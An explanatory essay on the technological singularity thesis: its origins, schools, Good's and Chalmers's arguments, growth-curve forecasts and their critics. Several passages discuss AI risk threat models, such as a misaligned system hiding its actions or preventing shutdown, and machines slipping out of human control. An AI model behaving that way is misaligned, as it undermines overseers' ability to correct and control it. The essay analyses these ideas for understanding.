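# The technological singularity thesis as a framing for AI risk

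## What the singularity thesis claims and what it is compared with

The technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines, or people with technologically enhanced minds, become more intelligent than any human has ever been. The singularity thesis is that this moment will come, and that change afterwards will be too fast or too strange for people to predict and steer events as they have so far. Mathematicians, novelists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed versions of the thesis since the mid-twentieth century. Some hoped for an end to disease and poverty, and others feared the end of humanity.

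The word "singularity" went out of fashion but has recently come back. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, writers have used it inconsistently, and people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) now seldom use it. Some AI executives do use it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was in the singularity, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Whether such a statement is true, or alarming, depends on which of several claims the speaker means.

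### Where the word came from

The first known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

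Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without making clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and he mentions no intelligent machines. The surrounding passage is about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, though readers may connect the remark with AI because von Neumann had helped to found the theory of computing. Later writers have stated the remark more firmly than Ulam did. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, states that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity, whereas Ulam wrote only of an appearance. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who brought the word into wide use, was more careful. His slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), list Ulam's idea among the things to compare with the singularity, along with the invention of printing and the rise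 of humankind among the animals, which Vinge thought was perhaps the closest analogy.

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The kind that matters for forecasts occurs when the variable is time and some quantity becomes infinite on a finite date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation for the growth of knowledge X:

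X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ

With φ = 1, growth is exponential. Each doubling takes as long as the last, and X stays finite at every date, however steep the curve. With φ greater than 1, existing knowledge speeds up further discovery so much that X reaches infinity at some date T. For φ = 2, the solution is X = 1/(g(T − t)), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives an example with the same shape. Suppose that a machine slightly more intelligent than people takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. The second round takes one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers, a philosopher, does not expect this to happen, because physics sets limits, but he thinks the process might go far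 beyond human ability before reaching them. Sandberg likewise finds few people, if any, who believe in literal infinity. He complains that critics have been able to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical because the word sounds mathematical. He argues that a model that fails at date T may still fit the years before it well, and may mark a real change of regime.

Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam was writing for mathematicians, who would have known this, but one sentence is too little to show that he intended the technical meaning. That meaning would fit a collapse of prediction better than runaway growth.

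In physics, a singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of space and time, such as the one general relativity implies at the centre of a black hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there, while others hope for new phenomena. Vinge's slides draw on both mathematics and physics. He takes the loss of some regular property from mathematics, adding that nothing need become infinite, and he takes from physics the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Eden thinks the term comes from black holes and not from mathematics, but Vinge's list is evidence against this, and Ulam's use of the term is stronger evidence. The image of a blocked view strictly belongs to the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that light inside cannot cross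 to escape.

These two borrowings conflict. Anyone who computes the date on which a quantity becomes infinite has to trust the equation until very close to that date, which is what people who speak of a place where the model fails advise against.

### Three schools

The best-known classification of singularity ideas shows the same tension. In a short essay, Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), divided them into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and an ambitious "strong claim".

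Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who derives dates from growth curves. Its core claim is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have lived through, while advances in technology speed up further advances. On this view, things change faster now than 500 years ago, and changed faster then than 5,000 years ago. The school's strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

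The core claim of the event horizon school is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress to date, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past and be weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds exist is absolutely unpredictable, because a person would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. This rests on an analogy with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky assigns this school to Vinge, whose own wording could be milder. In *Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list, Vinge (1998) expected only progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

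The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing better machines. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with enhanced brains, for instance, would probably use them to design the next enhancement. Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The strong claim requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten before the process dies out, whereas with an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Yudkowsky argues that above an average of one, progress speeds up from the pace of neurons to the pace of transistors and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

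The three core claims are compatible and support one another. If technology accelerates, it will improve on human intelligence sooner. If the improved minds then improve themselves, they will move beyond human experience faster, and the world they make will be stranger.

The strong claims conflict with one another, as Yudkowsky shows with a forecast for 2099. The forecast extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But if machines more intelligent than people arrive before 2099, those machines will design the later chips. If the strong event horizon claim is right, nobody can know what they will do, so nobody can predict the rest of the curve. If the strong explosion claim is right, they will work at electronic speed and the curve is far too low. Extending the curve therefore conflicts with both claims. The two claims also conflict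 with each other, because the explosion claim includes a prediction that superhuman minds will continue the process up to the physical limits, and nobody can make that prediction if the event horizon claim is right.

So the word "singularity" conveys little on its own. Altman, for example, described the singularity of 2026 as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This describes accelerating change and doesn't commit him to an intelligence explosion or an event horizon.

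Other scholars divide the subject differently. Sandberg collects nine meanings, including the inflection point at which progress begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already objected that this is a definition with no argument attached, and that nothing follows from it. Sandberg too regards acceleration, the limit of prediction and the intelligence explosion as the main groups, and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion. Eden finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. All of these schemes classify growth or knowledge and the limits of each, and none includes what the new minds would want.

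### How far and how fast

A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Chalmers defines it as a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He admits that this assumes mice, people and machines can all be compared on a single scale, which some might reject. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether the machine is conscious.

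Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard or fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a soft or slow one lasts years or more. Vinge said in his talk that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning, while in a soft one people might still be arguing about when it began and ended. He found many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake that quite possibly nobody could plan for. Speed affects danger mainly by determining how many mistakes people have time to notice and repair.

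An intelligence explosion can still follow a soft takeoff. AISafety.info gives the example of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who predicts a slow takeoff but still thinks an explosion is very likely, since a feedback loop can start slowly and accelerate without a sudden jump. A hard takeoff could also happen without machines that improve themselves, if human engineers made a large enough leap on their own.

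### AI risk and two other arguments for it

The AI risk relevant to judging the thesis is the danger that people lose control of AI systems, with consequences up to and including human extinction. Job losses, biased software and criminal use of chatbots are real concerns, but they are separate from this risk.

The singularity thesis does not imply AI risk without a further premise. Chalmers lists both a cure for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possible results of an intelligence explosion. Eden distinguishes two scenarios that are both called the singularity. In one, artificial minds overtake people and may threaten them, while in the other, people merge with their technology and overcome ageing and hunger. Two other arguments start from premises more directly related to danger.

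One is the argument from capability growth, the measured rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not AI itself causes the rise. If test results keep improving, systems will eventually be able to get around the safeguards and the people meant to contain them. The growth need not accelerate. In a sketch that Sandberg takes from Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + bt. People notice small differences near their own level and hardly any far below it, so the machines seem stuck for decades and then appear to jump as they pass through the narrow human range. Sandberg quotes a similar view from Vinge, who answered "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans.

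The other argument starts from misaligned objectives, where a system pursues a goal that differs from what its makers or users want. For example, a company might train a program to close customer complaints quickly, and the program might learn, without any malice, to mark them as resolved without resolving them. A far more capable system with a goal just as slightly wrong could foresee that its makers would switch it off once they noticed. It would then have a reason to hide what it was doing or to prevent the shutdown. Eden reports that nearly all serious writers on the singularity reject the malevolent robots of films and locate the danger in this kind of indifference.

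This second argument depends on a capable system, but not on a date or a feedback loop. It is hard to reconcile with the strong event horizon claim, because saying that such a system would resist being switched off means predicting the behaviour of a mind that may be cleverer than a human one.

Three questions help distinguish the arguments, whether they rest on an essay, a measurement or an accident. How fast do AI systems improve, and does AI itself drive the improvement? Can people predict or understand systems more capable than themselves? What goals do those systems pursue, and did people intend them? In his sentence, Ulam partly answers the first question by saying that technology is accelerating, and he only hints at an answer to the second. He doesn't address the third, because his remark is about technology in general.

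## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument behind the intelligence-explosion school takes up one paragraph of a long paper, Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper is mostly about how groups of neurons might store meaning, which Good hoped would help engineers build an artificial brain. Good had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, that Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good added a specific mechanism, in which machines design other machines.

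### The argument and its gaps

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. He infers that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

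Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies only that it is a better designer than any person. Since people designed the first such machine, it should be able to design something better than itself. That seems a fair argument for one round of improvement, but an explosion needs many rounds, and nothing in the definition implies that the second machine will improve on itself by as much as the first did, or as quickly.

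The definition also compares the machine with individual people, but large teams design computers with the help of other computers. In a mailing-list debate on the singularity (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman in what they can produce. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. A machine cleverer than any engineer at Boeing might still be worse than the company at designing aircraft. Thousands of copies of the machine might close that gap, but the argument would then need a premise about copies as well as one about intelligence.

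Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had sketched a route to the first machine. He suggested starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever progressed, though far from infinitely fast. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling but probably did not, and that if it did, specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

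The 1965 paper uses the same idea to answer B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good's answer, quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, was that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but that it was "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. The explosion argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than people, so it relies heavily on this guess to get from human-level machines to that starting point.

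Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. Nobody built one by either date, which counts against his estimates of cost and difficulty, but not against his conditional claim that such a machine, once built, would set off an explosion. Nobody has yet been able to test that claim. He was more accurate about the machinery, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

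### Chalmers's three premises

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers fills in the stretch between human-level machines and Good's starting point. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

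Chalmers's three premises imply that there will be AI++. He allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a reader could accept all three premises and still expect a slow takeoff.

The first premise rests mainly on the idea that the brain is a machine. If so, people should eventually be able to reproduce its workings in a computer. Chalmers adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The philosopher Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem with the reasoning is that human life may end long before any singularity.

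Chalmers's second premise requires that people create AI by an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Programming probably qualifies because, as LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* explains, all known software seems open to improvement. Biological reproduction probably doesn't, since, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. This leaves a gap between the first two premises. The simplest argument for expecting AI at all is that people could copy a brain, but someone who can copy a brain without understanding it may not know how to make a better one. They could run the copy faster, but that would not obviously make it a better brain.

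The third premise repeats the step. If a machine can build a successor more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same, then enough rounds should lead to superintelligence. This works only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, twenty-five generations give more than a tenfold increase. If the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, infinitely many generations give an increase of about 21%. Chalmers therefore relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Most of the later debate about growth has been over whether this thesis holds.

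All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or active prevention, that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Good described one in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace itself. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Diminishing returns would not count as a defeater, because they would mean that the ability was missing. Chalmers thinks the main obstacles are likely to involve motivation rather than capacity.

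Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them. Chalmers's exception for anything that might get in the way is harder to defend, because it makes the argument difficult to refute by waiting to see what happens. The argument is better read as a claim about what would be possible than as a forecast.

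### Doublings that take half as long each time

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson looked for a coherent argument for explosive growth. The closest he had seen was an example in Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he quoted to the mailing list. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as capable as people then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling, which again requires two years' worth of thought, takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months. In Yudkowsky's telling, computing power reaches infinity another six months later, for a total of four years. Chalmers's later example of machines that design their successors also takes four years.

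The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. Hanson's main objection to explosive growth was that people make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and further schooling eventually adds less to productivity. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century as people found better ways to teach and think, but the rise did not accelerate. For decades computers had made engineers effectively "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, because design tasks had become harder too.

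How much harder does each doubling of speed need to get? Suppose each one takes a fixed multiple of the thought the previous one took, and the computers doing the thinking are twice as fast each time.

| Thought needed, compared with the previous doubling | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, … | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.125, … | Infinite speed after 8 years |
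| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, … | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Growth that keeps slowing |

In Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, the first row corresponds to φ = 2 and the third to φ = 1. Hanson is surely right that improvements get harder, but this rules out an explosion only if they get harder at least as fast as the researchers get faster.

Hanson also tested the example against history. If the speed of progress depends on the total amount of thinking that humanity does, computers should have improved faster as the population grew. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but hardware's doubling time had not shortened to match. If the speed depends on the thinking that goes into hardware research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson did not think anyone would expect that. Both points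 have some force, although they concern adding more people who think at the same speed. Two researchers cannot always do in one year what one does in two, because some steps have to wait for others. Computers that each think twice as fast might avoid part of that problem.

Sullivan raised a different objection. Yudkowsky had described Moore's law as the rate of progress that "constant, unenhanced minds" achieve, but engineers already used chips to design and simulate the next chips. That feedback loop had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive. Earlier that month, Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, had answered this kind of objection by suggesting that the world might still have too little computing power for it to contribute much.

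Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day, saying he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He said the scenario was not plausible, since nothing justified extending the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still called it a pessimistic projection, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as distinct from speed. He argued that once technology improves intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far it has already gone, and positive feedback "vastly speeds things up".

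Yudkowsky concedes the numbers here but keeps the principle. The principle doesn't establish how large the effect is, and his comparison with a chain reaction depends on whether each improvement triggers more or less than one other. In the same message he gave an estimate that the doubling example doesn't support: with as much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, and the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

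Yudkowsky later addressed the question of size in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which appears in the collected Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. The paper is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. Natural selection kept enlarging and rewiring the brains of human ancestors, which suggests that more intelligence remained advantageous, without steeply diminishing returns. This is reasonable evidence that there was no barrier just below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about speed, since selection favored reproductive success and had millions of years to work.

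### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad restates the case against explosive growth, arguing that the singularity hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, so it concerns how fast machines improve as well as how intelligent they become.

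One of his reasons is the same as Hanson's, but with better data. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This counts against Chalmers's third premise, because it suggests that equal gains in intelligence would not keep producing equal gains in design. But the figure is less damaging than it looks, because chip density doubled about twenty times over the period, so the effort rose by only about 15% per doubling. In the table above, it has to rise by 100% per doubling to prevent an explosion. At 15%, the four years become a little under five.

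That calculation depends on the assumption that faster chips make proportionately better researchers, which Thorstad also disputes. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance at tasks such as chess and Go. If research follows the same pattern, a machine that runs a thousand times faster might be only modestly better at it. This is a more serious challenge to the proportionality thesis than the number of chip researchers, but strength at Go is a poor guide to what a thousand years of research in one year would achieve.

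A second objection concerns bottlenecks. A process with many parts can't go faster than its slowest part allows, however much the others improve. Suppose a doubling takes two years, of which 90% is thinking and 10% is building and testing hardware. If the thinking became instantaneous, each doubling would still take about two and a half months. Growth would never become infinite, after four years or later, but there would be about five doublings a year, a 32-fold increase. Bottlenecks therefore weaken the "soon after" claims in the second and third premises, and how badly depends on how much of the work machines cannot speed up. A bottleneck that took up half of the original two years would leave a doubling every year, which is fast but unlikely to bring human affairs to an end.

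Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms, and faster computers need energy and money. These limits count against the last part of the third premise, the progress from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers had already conceded that physics would stop the process somewhere, so the two disagree about where. A limit just above the human level would defeat Chalmers's argument, but one far above it would make little practical difference.

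Yudkowsky and Chalmers had both published answers to the general objection before Thorstad's paper appeared. Yudkowsky cited evidence from evolution. Chalmers suggested that a 10% increase in intelligence may lead to a next generation that is more than 10% better, noting that the difference between Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. But the easy parts of Turing's problem were still unsolved, so his case shows that talent matters a great deal in the first round, not whether the tenth round would go as well. AI laboratories have since begun to measure how much of their research AI systems do, which is a more direct way to find out.

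### What the argument implies about danger

The best-known sentence in Good's paper is usually quoted without its ending. Barrat points out that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good apparently did not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves. But they can rely on its advice about control only if it is already honest and cooperative, so they must solve much of the control problem before they can use the advice.

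An explosion would make this problem urgent. If one machine designs the next within months, a mistake in the first could pass to its successors before anyone corrects it, and the successors would be harder to contain. This is a reason to settle the question of control early. But Good's argument and Chalmers's three premises are about what machines could do, and they give no reason to think that the machine would be hostile or disobedient. Thorstad's objections, if they succeed, would give people more time, but a machine could still be disobedient.

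The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society and wrote a short third-person autobiography for the occasion. In it, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings". Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, and it seems to have become known through Barrat's book. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and quotes Good's own words at some length, so the change of mind looks well established.

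The reason for it is less clear. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, writes that Good came to expect machines that would amend their own programming and slip out of human control, rather than hostile machines. Gray was reviewing Barrat's book, so he is not an independent source, and the passage Barrat quotes does not mention machines amending their programming. The only cause Good names there is competition between countries.

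Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wrote of machines that were "properly 'motivated'". He answered the objection that a machine without feelings could have no motives by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had them. Good saw that the outcome would depend on the machines' aims, but his argument for an explosion does not explain how engineers would give a machine the right aim, or why they might fail.

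## Growth curves with a date: von Foerster and Kurzweil

Good first considered what machines might be able to do, then guessed at a date. Other writers extrapolated a date from a growth curve. The most exact of these forecasts was about human population, not machines, and its date, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who all worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of the world's population, covering the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues guessed that people are an exception because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against nature and develop better technology, so its growth rate should rise with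 its size.

That makes the equation almost the same as Sandberg's equation for knowledge with φ = 2, except that the growing quantity is people. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator shrinks toward zero and N grows without limit. The paper calls this point a "singularity", in the mathematical sense.

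The curve is very nearly a hyperbola, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, unlike that of an exponential. In 1960 the formula implied growth of about 1.5% a year, and an exponential growing at that rate doubles every 47 years. On the hyperbola, each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date. That date was 67 years away in 1960, so the next doubling should take about 33 years, the one after that 17 and the next 8.

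| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Exponential from 1960 at 1.5% a year (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

The hyperbola predicted world population well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that it consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes a 1987 paper titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had the population ahead of the curve in 1994, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026)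 says it fell behind around 1993. The difference matters little because the population and the curve were so close by then.

After that, the formula's predictions quickly became absurd. It gives about 62 trillion people for the day before doomsday, or one for every two square metres of land. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the actual population in October 2026 as around 8.3 billion.

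It is debatable how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the forecast. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) takes this as a sign that the exact day was a joke. The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. But when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions, according to SciTechDaily. They also proposed cutting the birth rate to about half and holding the population steady with a control mechanism they named the "peoplo-stat". The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, though no such mechanism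 was built.

### Why the fit broke

The total population fell below the curve in the 1990s, but the feedback that was supposed to drive its growth had failed much earlier. Annual growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula requires about 1.6% in 1963 and about 14% in 2020. The growth rate began to fall three years after the paper appeared, but the total stayed on or above the curve for another thirty years, so anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory was holding up well.

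IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* attributes the fall in fertility to easier access to contraception, more education and employment for women, the growth of cities and changing family choices. None of these is a shortage of food or technology. Von Foerster and colleagues were largely right that people would keep finding ways to feed themselves, but they wrongly assumed that people who could support more children would go on having them.

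Birchenall argues that they mistook the conditions of their own period for permanent ones. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko similarly finds that the hyperbola fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000, a period he connects with fossil fuels. Growth before 1700 followed a slower curve with a singularity in the year 3130. This undermines the 1960 paper's claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years.

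Yakovenko then fits a replacement curve, on which the population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion. The 2026 figure, 8.3 billion, is already higher. He used World Bank data, which run slightly below the United Nations' numbers, and that may explain part of the gap. But the United Nations expects the population to keep growing until the mid-2080s and reach about 10.3 billion. If that forecast is even roughly right, his curve will fail too.

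*1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) treats the breakdown of a feedback loop as the important event. More people had meant more ideas, and more ideas had supported more people. Once population growth slowed, so did the supply of new researchers. Alexander suggests that AI might repair the loop by turning money into researchers, without waiting for people to be born and educated. This applies Good's feedback argument to the whole economy. It is a better reason to expect acceleration than the shape of the old curve, because people can measure the mechanism it proposes.

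### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil's curves are about technology, mainly the amount of computing that a dollar buys. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he set out his school's core idea, that advances in technology speed up further ones. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

In the simplest version, knowledge W grows exponentially, with W′ = cW. Kurzweil adds that as computing becomes more useful, people also spend more on it. If that spending grows exponentially as well, the equation becomes

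W′ = c·e^(rt)·W

The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Its doubling times shrink, as they do on von Foerster's hyperbola, but W stays finite at every date.

Kurzweil therefore bases his date on when machine intelligence will far exceed human intelligence, rather than on a point where the curve becomes infinite. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or about 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If a trillion dollars a year were spent on computing at that price, the machine intelligence created in one year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He considered that change profound enough to call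 it the singularity.

Kurzweil chose the figure of a billion, and the curve itself has no special point in 2045. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a threshold of a million would put the singularity ten years earlier on the same curve. His date for human-level AI is easier to test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

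*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates but describes a different route to machine intelligence. In 2005 Kurzweil expected researchers to develop the software of intelligence largely by scanning the brain and working out its principles. The later book gives much more weight to large neural networks trained on text, which researchers built without first understanding the brain. It also describes the singularity in more personal terms, as the point at which people have merged with AI and multiplied their mental capacity millions of times.

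This merger is Kurzweil's answer to the worry that people will not understand their successors. He accepts that an unenhanced person would find the world after 2045 very hard to grasp. But he expects microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the neocortex to computers during the 2030s. The successors would then be enhanced humans, whose ability to understand the world would grow as the world became more complex.

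The merger raises difficulties even for a reader who accepts the robots. Kurzweil's timetable has human-level AI arriving in 2029 and the merger complete only in 2045, which leaves up to sixteen years in which machines could pull ahead of people who cannot yet keep up. Some people would presumably refuse the implants and still face the problem. It is also unclear how much say the original person would have in a mind that was almost entirely machine. If the machine part had its own aims, merging with it would not obviously be better than living alongside it.

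### S-curves and the complexity brake

The oldest objection to extending a growth curve is that most growth levels off. Bacteria in a dish follow an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the usual equation, the per-capita growth rate is r(1 − N/M), where N is the population, M is the ceiling, and r is the rate with no ceiling. When N is 1% of M, the growth rate is still 99% of r, so early data are almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

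Kurzweil agrees that every technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one flattens, the pressure to find a replacement grows and the next technology starts a new curve. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. That is a record of only five technologies, and nothing guarantees a sixth when it is needed. Population growth also changed regime around 1700, on Yakovenko's account, and when that burst faded, no faster one replaced it.

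In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a more specific objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *Technology Review*. They argued that faster hardware is not enough, because writing the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They said progress towards that understanding runs into a "complexity brake", because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

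Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that software had also improved quickly. He cited a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen thought, because the part of the genome that specifies it would compress to about 25 million bytes.

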